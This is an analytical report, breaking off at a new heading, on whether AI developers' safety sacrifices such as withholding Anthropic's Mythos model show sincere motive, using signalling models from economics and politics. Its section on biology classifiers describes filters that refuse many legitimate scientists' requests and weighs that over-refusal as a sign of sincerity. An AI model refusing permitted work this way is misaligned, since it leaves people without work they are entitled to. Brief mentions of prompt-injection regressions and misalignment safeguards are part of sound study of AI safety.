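# Which AI Safety Sacrifices Still Reveal Motive Once Private Benefits Are Counted

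## What a costly signal is, and why an AI developer's motive matters

Costly signalling theory explains how observers can learn about something they cannot see from what another party is willing to give up. Economists apply it to job applicants, biologists to animals, and scholars of international relations to governments that threaten war or promise peace. It also bears on a dispute about AI developers. Some have withheld finished models, refused customers or paused training, and some of their leaders have given away or pledged part of their wealth. Defenders take these sacrifices as proof that the people in charge care about the dangers of what they build. Sceptics reply that the same acts attract admiration, recruits, investors and favourable regulation, so a company that cared only about money might have done them too.

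### Why outsiders ask about motive

People outside an AI company care about its motives mainly as a clue to what it will do. They cannot see much of the relevant conduct, such as how long the testers had, which warnings a manager overruled, or how staff use a powerful model in the months before its release. They also cannot see how the company will act when a safety measure that is now profitable stops being so, because a rival has pulled ahead or a worrying test result has come in a week before a launch. Past good behaviour is a poor guide to what the company will do then if that behaviour has so far been profitable.

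The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, reports in Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026) that these commitments already tend to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. One case is GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. The group reads OpenAI's own rules as requiring models with that rating to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its makers did not intend, and classifies the release as evasion. This is a critic's account, and a company may depart from its own rule out of greed or because it honestly thinks the rule is badly drafted. The reason to ask about motive is to tell these explanations apart.

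In this report, a *sincere* developer is one that will accept some net private loss for the sake of safety. An *insincere* developer takes a safety measure only when its private benefits exceed its cost. *Private benefits* are any returns to the company or its leaders, such as reputation, staff, investment, customers, influence or favourable rules. The *net cost* of a measure is its cost minus those benefits, as the company expected them when it made the choice. An insincere developer need not lie or wish anyone harm. It may run excellent safety tests for years because customers want them, and it behaves differently from a sincere developer only when a safety measure has a net cost.

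Sincerity is also a matter of degree: how much would a company lose, and for how much safety? It might give up a week's lead over its rivals but not a year's, or a contract but not a whole line of business. Its sincerity can change, too. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that the standard signalling models treat a state's character as fixed, although its personnel change and so do the aims of the people who stay. A company can replace its board or chief executive faster than most countries can change course, so evidence about its motives becomes less reliable over time.

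A sincere developer can still be unsafe, because good intentions do not guarantee good judgement or working technical methods. An outsider who has settled the question of motive still has to examine both. Suppose that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is as sincere as its admirers believe. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, found that the company's Mythos 5 model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and at handling users at risk of self-harm. Anthropic disclosed both regressions in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks, but the researchers thought it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. They found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

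### Spence's two workers

A developer's statements about itself reveal little about its motive. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) argues that a declaration of ethical commitment can indicate ethical intent only if the companies that make such declarations reliably behave better than those that don't. Any company can publish a list of principles, so the list alone doesn't distinguish developers with ethical intent from those without it.

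*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models an employer who cannot tell good workers from weak ones before hiring them. A weak worker produces 1 unit of value and a good one produces 2, and the employer pays each person what he expects that person to produce. Schooling teaches nothing useful in this model, but it is easier for the good worker. *y* units of schooling cost a weak worker *y* and a good worker *y*/2, where cost includes time and mental strain as well as money.

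Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A weak worker would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by going to school, less than the 1 he earns without it, so he doesn't go. A good worker would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than 1, so she does. The employer then finds that educated workers produce 2 and uneducated ones 1, so he has no reason to change his pay scale. Economists call this outcome *separating* because only one kind of person takes the costly step, which lets the employer tell the two kinds apart. In Spence's example it can arise for any school requirement between 1 and 2 units. Below 1, weak workers would also find schooling worthwhile, and above 2, even good workers would not.

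The opposite outcome is *pooling*, in which both kinds do the same thing, so the employer can't tell them apart. Suppose half the workers are weak, and the employer pays 1.5 (the average) to anyone with 0.4 units of schooling and 1 to anyone without. After the cost of schooling, a weak worker who enrols ends up with 1.1 and a good worker with 1.3. Both enrol, because either would get only 1 without the diploma.

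Pooling can also happen when nobody enrolls. Suppose the requirement is again 1.5 units, but the employer assumes that people without schooling are an average mix and pays them 1.5. The good worker would end up with only 1.25 if she enrolled, so she doesn't, and neither does anyone else. The absence of a dramatic sacrifice therefore doesn't show that an AI developer is insincere, because its audience may already have been giving it enough credit.

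The size of the cost reveals very little in any of these cases. Spence shows that if schooling cost both workers the same, it could not convey any information about them, however expensive it was, though people might still rationally buy it. Schooling separates the workers when it is harder for one of them to justify than for the other. Likewise, a billion-dollar safety programme does not reveal a developer's motive if a sincere and an insincere developer would both fund it.

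A signal of the right size may also be unavailable. Spence considers schooling that comes only in blocks of one unit or three. One unit doesn't distinguish the good worker from others, and three units cost her more than the higher wage is worth. Rosenstock sees a similar problem for AI developers, since a signal that is easy to send requires no real change in behaviour, while a more demanding one may be incompatible with competitive success. A sincere company could therefore have no way to signal its motive convincingly and remain competitive.

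The AI case differs from Spence's model in two ways. First, his workers differ in what schooling costs them, whereas two developers that turn down the same contract may lose the same revenue but differ in what they gain. A sincere developer values the reduction in danger for its own sake, which makes up for part of its loss, whereas an insincere one puts no value on it and needs some other compensation before it will act. Second, Spence considered only people who enter the market so rarely that they have no reason to build a reputation for honesty. AI developers are few, prominent and always in public view. A good reputation gives them a reason to keep their word, and it is also one of the benefits of a well-publicised sacrifice.

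Biologists developed a similar idea separately. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail impresses peahens because it is a handicap that only a healthy male can survive. Many of his colleagues doubted this, since the tail burdens healthy males too. The idea won wide acceptance after Alan Grafen gave it a mathematical form in 1990. His version needed Spence's condition, which here means that a longer tail must burden a weak male more than a strong one. Popular accounts of the handicap principle often leave this out and conclude that waste proves quality, but a tail that burdened every male equally would prove nothing about his health.

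### Four kinds of cost

Governments face a harsher form of this problem, because a state that threatens war has a strong incentive to bluff. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make themselves believed. They can *sink costs* by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or *tie their hands* by making a commitment so publicly that their own citizens will punish them for breaking it.

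Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) found that Fearon's pair combined two separate distinctions, which are whether the signaller incurs the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on what the signaller goes on to do. Together these distinctions give four kinds of cost, of which scholars had named only two. Quek called the others *installment costs*, which the signaller will incur in the future whatever it does, and *reducible costs*, which it incurs at once but can recover by keeping its word. Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory is a sunk cost, and running it each year is an installment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost because a government recovers some of the expense only if it goes to war. Quek also gives a domestic example, in which someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel is more believable if their bags are already packed.

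*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the scheme to AI, for both governments and companies.

| Kind of cost | When the signaller pays | Does the bill depend on later conduct? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | Large investments in testbeds and other testing facilities |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the signaller pays only if it breaks the commitment | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
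| Installment | Later | No | Accounting tools for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible | At once | Yes, the signaller can offset the cost over time | Investments in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect |

CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender loses something if it backs down. That fits tied hands well but sunk costs badly, because a testing facility costs the same whether or not its owner abides by the results. A wider definition is more useful here, in which a costly signal is an act that conveys information because some kinds of actor would find it too costly. Real acts also mix the four kinds of signal. A company that builds a testing laboratory has a sunk cost in the building, an installment cost in the salaries, and slightly tied hands if it has publicly promised to abide by the testers' findings.

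Sunk costs fail as signals when an insincere party gains more from being trusted than a sincere one. Patell and Guest give the extreme case of a government that secretly intends to exploit an overwhelming advantage in AI. It gains more from calming its rivals than a peaceful government would, so it will match any sunk cost the peaceful one incurs and then wait for its chance. Patell and Guest find that installment costs can be imitated in the same way. Few companies stand to gain that much, and the argument weakens as the prize shrinks, but an insincere developer that expects trust to be very lucrative has the same reason to incur costs early.

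Tied hands work only if somebody will still be able and willing to impose the penalty, and only if the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the promise. A developer may escape the penalty by quietly rewriting its policy before the promise is tested. Quek points out that a signaller who can stop incurring installment costs may do so, and observers may then want a binding promise as well. Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising, and suggest an escrow in which a government deposits assets that it recovers only by keeping its commitment. They concede that governments have little experience with such arrangements, and that the deposit would have to be worth more than the government could gain by cheating.

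### Signals and indices

All four kinds belong to acts that people perform partly to convince an audience. The political scientist Robert Jervis thought observers should also look beyond such acts. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) he separated *signals* from *indices*. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile in the journal *PS*, explains that an actor can send signals of its intentions "on the cheap", whereas indices are too costly or too integral to the actor to fake easily. A diplomatic note is a signal, while a tremor in the diplomat's voice is an index if he cannot fake it. Jervis was puzzled that governments rely so heavily on signals; Quek quotes his remark that President Kennedy's moves in the Berlin crisis of 1961 were cheap and did little to improve the American military position.

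Spence borrowed the two words and narrowed them. For him, a signal is a characteristic a person can change at some cost, such as schooling, and an index is one he cannot change, such as age. He counts a police record or a service record as an index, since nobody can change the past. For a company, the equivalent is what it did before it knew anyone would ask. Rosenstock makes the related point that AI developers do not get to choose which of their actions inform other people, since any visible output may do so, whether or not anyone meant it to. A hiring decision or an internal email that surfaces in a lawsuit can be better evidence than a press release, because the people behind it were probably trying to get something done rather than make an impression.

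An index keeps this advantage only while the actor does not know that others are reading it, or cannot manipulate it. Jervis discussed how states manipulate indices once they know others are reading them. Similarly, an executive who expects his emails to leak can write them with outside readers in mind.

The sacrifices that AI developers advertise are signals in Jervis's sense, and they persuade because they are costly. But the cost is weak evidence of motive if the developer gets something in return. Spence remarked that if education were too productive relative to its cost, everyone would invest heavily in it and it might cease to work as a signal. A safety measure is also productive if it attracts engineers, reassures corporate customers and gets legislators to listen. A company can spend a great deal on such a measure as an investment, so an outsider has to ask whether a company indifferent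 to safety, expecting the same returns, would have spent the money too.

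## How private benefits cancel the information in a sacrifice

Suppose an AI developer can turn down a contract because it thinks the customer would use its model dangerously. Doing so costs the company *c* in lost profit but brings private benefits worth *b*. A sincere developer would give up to *v* in profit for the added safety, while *v* is zero for an insincere developer.

The insincere developer turns the contract down when *b* is greater than *c*. The sincere one does so when *v* + *b* is greater than *c*, that is, when *b* is greater than *c* − *v*. An observer who knows *b* therefore learns something about motive only if *b* lies between *c* − *v* and *c*, because the two kinds of developer behave differently only in that range.

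If *c* is $100 million and *v* is $60 million, the sincere developer acts when the private benefit is above $40 million, and the insincere one acts when it is above $100 million.

| Private benefit *b* | Sincere developer's gain from acting (*v* + *b* − *c*) | Insincere developer's gain from acting (*b* − *c*) | Who turns the contract down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −20 | −80 | Neither |
| 50 | +10 | −50 | Only the sincere one |
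| 120 | +80 | +20 | Both |

When the private benefit is 50, turning down the contract shows that the developer is sincere, because an insincere one would not accept a net cost of 50. It also shows that *v*, the value the developer places on the added safety, is at least 50, though it could be 60 or 600.

At a benefit of 120, an observer learns nothing about the company's motive from its decision to turn down the contract, because a sincere developer and a cynical one would both refuse it. If she gave the company an even chance of being sincere beforehand, she should still give it an even chance afterwards. She also shouldn't treat the profit as a sign of cynicism, as critics of AI companies sometimes do, because a sincere developer would have had even more reason to refuse.

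When the private benefit is 20, even the sincere developer signs the contract, and only a larger benefit makes the sacrifice possible. To show that a sacrifice was uninformative, a critic therefore has to show that the company's expected gain was about as large as the cost, or larger, and not just that the company gained something.

### Guessing at the benefit

Outsiders rarely know the private benefit *b*, and the company's executives may never have written down what they expected to gain. Suppose an observer thinks any benefit from 0 to 200 is equally likely. The sincere developer acts if the benefit is above 40, which has a probability of 160/200, or 0.8. The insincere one acts if it is above 100, which has a probability of 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, so the act is 1.6 times as probable from a sincere developer as from an insincere one.

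The observer updates her opinion by multiplying her earlier odds by this ratio. If those odds were even, they become 1.6 to 1, so a sacrifice of a hundred million dollars raises her probability only modestly, from 50% to 62% (1.6/2.6).

Now suppose she learns that the company could not have hoped for a benefit above 110, perhaps because the deal was too obscure to attract much notice. If any benefit from 0 to 110 is equally likely, the sincere developer acts with probability 70/110 and the insincere one with probability 10/110. The ratio is 7, which raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to 88%. A more suspicious observer, who began by giving the company a one in ten chance of being sincere, would end at 44% here and only 15% with the wider range.

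In both cases the company gave up the same contract and cared the same amount about safety, and only the observer's estimate of the largest plausible benefit changed. Establishing an upper limit on that benefit can therefore matter more than establishing how much the company gave up, although companies and journalists usually report the amount given up.

A larger sacrifice can be weaker evidence of sincerity. Suppose the contract is worth 1,000 and the private benefit could be anything from 0 to 2,000, while *v* stays at 60. The insincere developer acts 50% of the time and the sincere one 53%, so the ratio is 1.06, and even odds that the developer is sincere rise only to 51%. The cost has risen by 900, but uncertainty about the benefit has grown so much with it that the developer's concern for safety hardly affects what it does. The larger sacrifice recovers its value as evidence only if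 it also produces more safety. If *v* rose to 600, the ratio would be 1.6 again.

Signing the contract can be informative too. With benefits from 0 to 200, the sincere developer signs with probability 0.2 and the insincere one with probability 0.5. The ratio is 0.4, which lowers a 50% probability of sincerity to 29%. With benefits from 0 to 110, the ratio is still 0.4 (40/110 divided by 100/110). In this example, an observer should think equally badly of a company that signs in either case, but much better of one that declines when the possible benefits are small than when they are large.

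This applies only if the company had a real chance to act and the benefit could have been large enough to change a sincere developer's decision. If everyone knew that the benefit was 20, sincere and insincere developers alike would sign, so signing would not help tell them apart. A company that the public already trusts may be in that position.

### Wealth and belief

The calculation so far assumes that the two developers differ only in how much they care about safety, but they may also differ in how badly they need the money. A company with large reserves can wait years for the benefits of a better reputation, while one that has to meet its payroll cannot. Suppose the private benefit is 80, and losing the contract is equivalent to a loss of 70 for the rich company and 150 for the poor one. If the rich company is insincere, it still turns the contract down, since 80 is more than 70. If the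 poor company is sincere, it signs, since 60 + 80 is less than 150. An observer who looked only at their decisions would get both motives wrong.

Differences in belief can have the same effect. The value *v* depends on how much a company cares about preventing harm and how much harm it thinks the act would prevent. If two companies care equally but one thinks the customer is only a third as dangerous, its *v* is 20 instead of 60. At a private benefit of 50, the more worried company turns the contract down (60 + 50 is more than 100) and the calmer one signs (20 + 50 is less). The calmer company may be mistaken, but its decision isn't evidence that it is insincere.

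Fear can also make a selfish company cautious. If an insincere developer thinks a disaster would bring ruinous lawsuits and drive away its customers, avoiding that disaster is a private benefit. If the avoided losses are worth 60 and other private benefits are worth 50, the total of 110 is enough for the developer to turn down the contract out of self-interest. So before inferring motive from a sacrifice, an observer has to consider what the company believed about the danger and its own exposure to it.

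### Rewards that everyone can see

The difficulty would remain even if companies published all their private benefits. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) shows why. In its model, a person decides how much to do for others, for example by giving blood or volunteering. She may care about the cause, want the reward on offer, or want to look generous. An observer sees only what she does, which reflects the sum of the three motives. Even if he knows the exact size of the reward, he does not know how much she wanted it.

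Suppose altruism and desire for money vary independently and everyone cares equally about appearances. Let *y* be the reward for each unit of good done, and let θ be the spread in people's desire for money relative to the spread in their altruism. When someone does more good than expected, an observer should attribute a fraction 1/(1 + θ²*y*²) of the excess to altruism. With no reward, the fraction is 1, so the observer can infer the person's altruism directly from their conduct. If θ is 1, the fraction falls to a half at a reward of 1, a fifth at 2, and a tenth at 3.

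Two AI developers might earn the same praise for the same safety measures, but one may be about to raise money from investors and so need the praise far more. That difference is enough to make their conduct poor evidence of their motives, even if outsiders could measure the praise exactly.

A reward can discourage the people it is meant to attract, because they lose the chance to show that they would have acted without it. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who invited 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52% of the women and 28% of the men agreed. When the experimenters offered about $7, the women's rate fell to 30%, while the men's rose to 37%, an increase that could be due to chance. When people could give the fee to a cancer charity, 53% of the women and 33% of the men agreed. Bénabou and Tirole explain the pattern by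 supposing that women care more than men about appearing compassionate, which the experiment fits but does not establish.

Companies or their leaders could try to remove the private benefit by giving the reward away, but observers may then suspect that they did so for appearances. Bénabou and Tirole argue that this suspicion can keep people from turning rewards down. Publicity raises the pressure to behave well, but if people differ in how much they care about their image, it also makes good conduct harder to interpret. In their model, once conduct is already very visible, making it eight times more visible only doubles the total reputational incentive, because observers give each good deed a quarter of the weight they gave it before. Bénabou and Tirole also report that anonymous gifts are typically less than 1% of the total, although people admire them most, which suggests that donors want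 to be seen giving.

The same model covers people who decline to help. How badly an observer should think of them depends on how many others helped and whether they had an excuse. Suppose altruism is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5, and only the least altruistic fifth decline. Their average is 0.1. But if half of all people face a hidden obstacle that prevents them from helping, most of those who decline had no choice, and the average among those who decline rises to 0.43. Similarly, a small AI company may never have refused a dangerous customer because it never had one. Compulsion also weakens the case for praise. If some companies adopted a safety measure only because an insurer or a large client insisted, an observer who cannot tell which ones should give every company that adopted it less credit.

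Psychologists and economists have also tested the effect of visible rewards in the laboratory. In an experiment called Click for Charity, 161 Princeton undergraduates pressed two keys in turn for up to five minutes, and each completed pair sent a small sum to a charity. The experimenters randomly assigned each student to the American Red Cross, which most of the student body respected, or the National Rifle Association, which most did not. Some students could also earn as much for themselves as they raised. Some had to tell the others at the end what they had raised and earned, while the rest worked in private.

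Among students who thought their charity was popular with their peers, those working in private pressed an average of 548 key pairs without pay and 740 with it. Those working in public averaged 822 without pay and 702 with it, a drop that could be due to chance. Pay raised effort in private but not in public, where it could make generosity look like greed. Fatigue does not explain why pay failed to raise effort in public, because 26 other students offered high pay to press the keys as fast as they could averaged 1,290 pairs. A similar trial with 151 people on exercise bikes at a gym gave weaker results in the same direction, but the experimenters could not assign the payments at random.

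The experimenters measured how hard people worked, but did not ask onlookers what they thought of the students who earned money. The results therefore show that people act as though a visible reward makes a good deed look worse, which is indirect evidence of how observers judge it. They also suggest why a donor might want to hide a benefit, since a reward that nobody knows about cannot lower anyone's opinion of the donor. In the contract example, an observer who wrongly believed that the private benefit could not exceed 110, when it could have reached 200, would put the chance of sincerity at 88% instead of 62%.

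### Higher stakes

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) extends the problem beyond charity. It distinguishes a person's *natural action*, what she would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, from her *gaming ability*, how easily she can do more to impress people. Observers want to know the natural action but see only her conduct, which depends on both. The more people gain by impressing their audience, the more their conduct reveals about gaming ability and the less it reveals about the natural action.

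In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2020) model visible conduct as the natural action, which is what someone would do unobserved, plus *s* times gaming ability. Gaming ability here includes skill, private gain and willingness to cheat, and *s* grows with the reward for looking good and with the ease of manipulation. Suppose company A would spend 8 on safety if nobody were watching and has a gaming ability of 1, while company B would spend 4 and has a gaming ability of 5. When *s* is 0.5, A spends 8.5 and B spends 6.5, so an outsider ranks them correctly. When *s* is 1, both spend 9, and an outsider can't tell them apart by their spending. When *s* is 2, A spends 10 and B spends 14, so B looks much better even though it cares less about safety.

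If natural action and gaming ability vary independently and equally widely, the share of the variation in conduct that reflects natural action is 1/(1 + *s*²). This is Bénabou and Tirole's fraction with θ equal to 1, and Frankel and Kartik count that earlier model as an instance of their own framework. They also find that showing people's conduct to additional observers can reduce what the existing observers learn from it. A safety policy may have been better evidence of motive when it interested only a few specialists, before investors and recruits began to read it too.

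One remedy is for the audience to reward visible conduct less than the evidence would justify. Companies then have less reason to inflate their conduct, so it becomes more informative. In Frankel and Kartik's calculations, the best weight to put on conduct is always somewhat below the one an audience would otherwise settle on, and it falls to about 79% of that weight when conduct is very easy to manipulate. The audience has to keep to the lower weight after seeing the conduct, when it would be tempted to use the evidence in full. A search engine can commit to a ranking formula in advance, but thousands of job applicants, investors and journalists cannot easily make a similar commitment about how they judge AI developers.

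Another possible remedy is to make the conduct harder to fake, but this can backfire. In *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, Gans and Kominers (2026) study markets that set prices, such as wages or credit terms, using a measure that people can game. If most of the variation in the measure comes from gaming, partly cleaning it up increases gaming, because trust in the measure grows faster than the opportunities to game it shrink. Outside audits of safety claims could have this effect if they made investors much more trusting while leaving many claims unaudited.

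A stronger objection to the whole line of argument is that gaming may do some good. Frankel and Kartik's main model treats the extra effort as pure manipulation, like stuffing a web page with keywords, but they note that audiences should reward conduct more strongly if the effort is productive. Safety work usually is. A company that tests its model thoroughly only to win applause still finds faults it can fix. Outsiders who want safer models therefore have a reason to keep applauding, even though the applause makes it harder to tell which companies would do the same work without it.

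Higher stakes do not always reduce information either. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) compared similar Brazilian students who took the same test either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as an entrance exam for the country's leading universities. The gap between rich and poor students widened when the stakes were high, which suggests that richer students had paid for preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did at university. Frankel and Kartik's framework allows for this if observers also value gaming ability, and the resources that help a student prepare for an exam may also help with a degree. The result matters most to an outsider who only wants to predict how an AI developer will behave while the present rewards last, because the developer's responsiveness to rewards is then part of what she wants to know. That responsiveness misleads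 her if she wants to know what the developer will do once those rewards disappear.

### How audiences judge costs

All these models assume an audience that reasons carefully about costs and benefits. In December 2017, Quek ran survey experiments with 1,707 American adults to test how people actually react to the four kinds of cost in his scheme. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek varied the kind of cost X had attached to the threat and its size, which was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

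| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Among the small costs, only the reducible cost, which X recovered by carrying out its threat, made the threat more believable. Small sunk, tied-hands and installment costs produced slightly lower ratings than no cost, though these differences could be due to chance. High sunk and tied-hands costs raised credibility. A high installment cost did not clearly raise it compared with no cost, perhaps because people discount what a country will pay later. Quek relates the weak effect of small costs to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender was unwilling to send a larger one. An AI developer that advertises a trivial sacrifice may run the same risk.

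These ratings need some caution because the wording of each description probably influenced people's answers. A cost of zero is the same for every kind of cost, yet the ratings for no cost ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, a wider gap than the effect of a high sunk cost. The participants were also judging imaginary countries, although Quek cites research finding that elites respond to costly signals much as the general public does.

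In earlier experiments from 2016, Quek had people play signalling games with real incentives. Players he had given a strong reason to stand firm were more likely to pay a sunk cost, so the payment was informative. But the players on the receiving end did not act on that information, and backed down just as often without the payment as with it.

Quek suggests that reducible costs work because people believe a threat more readily when the sender can get its money back by carrying it out. He leaves this as a conjecture for others to test, but if it is right, a private benefit can strengthen a company's promise when the company receives it only by keeping its word. An AI developer could use the kind of escrow that Patell and Guest suggest for governments, and get its deposit back only if independent testers confirm that it ran the safety tests it had promised. Outsiders would have good reason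 to expect the tests, but an insincere developer would run them too, to recover its deposit. Quek's participants were judging whether a country would do as it said. A refundable deposit can make a company's conduct predictable in that sense without revealing its motives.

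## Commercial restraint: withheld models, refused customers and paused training

### Mythos: four months off the market

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, the company thought a broad release would be irresponsible because the model was so good at attacking computer systems. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to find and repair software flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The programme started with about 40 companies, according to Small's *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision’* (2026), and included about 150 organisations in total, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). On 9 June Anthropic released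 Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with extra safeguards, to the public.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included the wait in a list of costly safety decisions that he posted in October in reply to a critic, according to Constantin (2026) in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*. He wrote that Anthropic had had Mythos-class models since February and that by waiting it probably "sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He did not put a dollar figure on the loss.

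In Anthropic's own test results, Mythos Preview solved 77.8% of the programming tasks in the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, against 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 54.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026). Programming is also where Anthropic is strongest commercially. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the company's share of corporate spending on AI coding at 54%.

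Four months probably overstates the sacrifice, though. Anthropic first had the model in February, and even a reckless company needs time to test and finish a product before selling it. If an insincere developer would have launched in April, Anthropic gave up only about two months of sales. PitchBook also argues that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value within six to 12 months, whereas companies that have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into their systems find it hard to leave. If so, Anthropic could give up part of its lead without losing many existing customers.

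Anthropic may also have lacked the computers to serve everyone. The security expert Bruce Schneier made this argument to Waters in *Anthropic's Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity*, noting that the company was already straining to meet demand for its coding tool. Its revenue fits that explanation. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Zvi Mowshowitz, thezvi) gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, up 45% from the second. These figures imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so quarterly sales rose to about two and a half times their earlier level while most customers could not buy the best model. If Anthropic was already selling everything its computers could produce, each answer from Mythos would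 have displaced work for another paying customer.

A company interested only in profit could have sold Mythos to the highest bidders, so scarce capacity doesn't explain everything. When Fable 5 went on sale in June, it cost twice as much per unit of text, according to Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt. In April Anthropic instead gave its partners $100 million in credits to use Mythos. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, and Waters suggests they might counter accusations of profiteering, but they took up computing time that it could have sold.

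The restriction brought Anthropic other benefits. It made Mythos famous, and Small reported that sceptics considered the whole warning a marketing ploy. Waters thought the mystique was useful to a company whose investors worry that AI models will become interchangeable. Software firms also had a commercial reason to want access, since being able to call their products "Mythos-vetted" would give them an advantage over suppliers that couldn't. Anthropic could have foreseen the attention, because OpenAI had attracted plenty when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and many of the same researchers now work at Anthropic. Finally, even a selfish company would have feared the lawsuits and strict new laws that could have followed if criminals had used a freely available Mythos to shut down a hospital or a power grid.

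OpenAI, a rival facing much the same choice, released a similar model to a limited number of customers in the same week. Waters concluded that outsiders could not tell how much of this was caution and how much was self-interest. Both companies may have been sincere, but short supply and fear of the consequences would probably have led even an insincere developer to restrict such a model at first.

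How long the restriction lasted is better evidence of motive than the restriction itself. Dianne Na Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, told Fortune in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the company released Fable 5 in June because it had become more confident in its safeguards. An insincere company might have released the model as soon as it had enough computers. But a June release also suited Anthropic's investors, because the company had confidentially filed to go public at the start of that month. The delay is therefore only modest evidence that Anthropic is sincere.

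The safeguards on Fable 5 may reveal more about motive than the celebrated delay. Anthropic had previously let large corporate customers require that it keep none of their data, but for its newest models it made them agree to let it keep everything for 30 days, which it said was solely for safety reviews. Masnick reports that this drove away some large enterprises, and that the guardrails often sent ordinary requests to an older, weaker model. Mowshowitz counts the data rule among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. Customers saw both measures as defects, so Anthropic could expect little praise for them. It gained some protection against misuse and the resulting liability, however, and stored data may help it catch competitors who copy its models.

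Motive is harder to infer when a company withholds a model without saying why. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described an unreleased model, "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), offers several plausible reasons for keeping it private, only some of which concern safety. The model could be too dangerous or too specialised to sell, its release could speed up other companies, or customers might not want it, given the modest take-up of Fable 5.

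### Filters that stop biologists

Anthropic uses *classifiers*, programs that screen requests and answers, to stop people from using its models to make biological weapons. Amodei says trials had shown worrying results and the company had blocked possible attempts at misuse. In the reply that Mowshowitz reprinted in thezvi, Amodei wrote that the filters stop so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors "sometimes sell against us by touting their more permissive bio capabilities". Most biology requests that Fable 5 blocks go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

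Most of the requests a strict filter blocks are legitimate because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose that 10 biology questions in every million come from someone trying to make a weapon. A filter that catches 9 of them and wrongly blocks one legitimate question in 1,000 will refuse about 1,000 legitimate questions per million. If catching all 10 means wrongly blocking one in 50, the filter will refuse about 20,000, so the company turns away 19,000 more legitimate questions from its customers to stop one more dangerous request.

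Any large developer has a selfish reason to install some filter, since a biological attack that used its model could ruin the company. A stricter filter than rivals use reveals more about motive. Anthropic's rivals face the same risk, yet by Amodei's account they choose looser filters. If he is right, fear of lawsuits alone does not lead a company to block as much as Anthropic does. The extra strictness also earns little praise, because a scientist whose request is refused usually concludes that the product is bad.

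The difference has other possible explanations. Anthropic may believe the danger is greater, which would be a difference in belief rather than motive. Its classifiers may also be less accurate than its rivals', so that it has to block more people for the same level of safety. Amodei concedes that months of work have not solved the problem. Losing biologists would also hurt Anthropic less than a company that depends on them, because programmers bring in so much of its revenue. OpenAI appears to be courting scientists, and has published LifeSciBench, a benchmark of 750 expert-written tasks in seven areas of biology, according to *AI 173*, a newsletter on the forum LessWrong.

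Amodei has a stake in the claim and gives no figure for lost sales. Still, an outsider could check much of it by putting the same legitimate biology questions to every company's model and counting the refusals, and could repeat the test each year. The filters are an installment cost in Quek's sense, which Anthropic could quietly stop incurring by loosening them. If Anthropic kept them strict while competitors won over its customers, that would be fairly good evidence of sincerity.

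### Refusing Chinese-controlled customers

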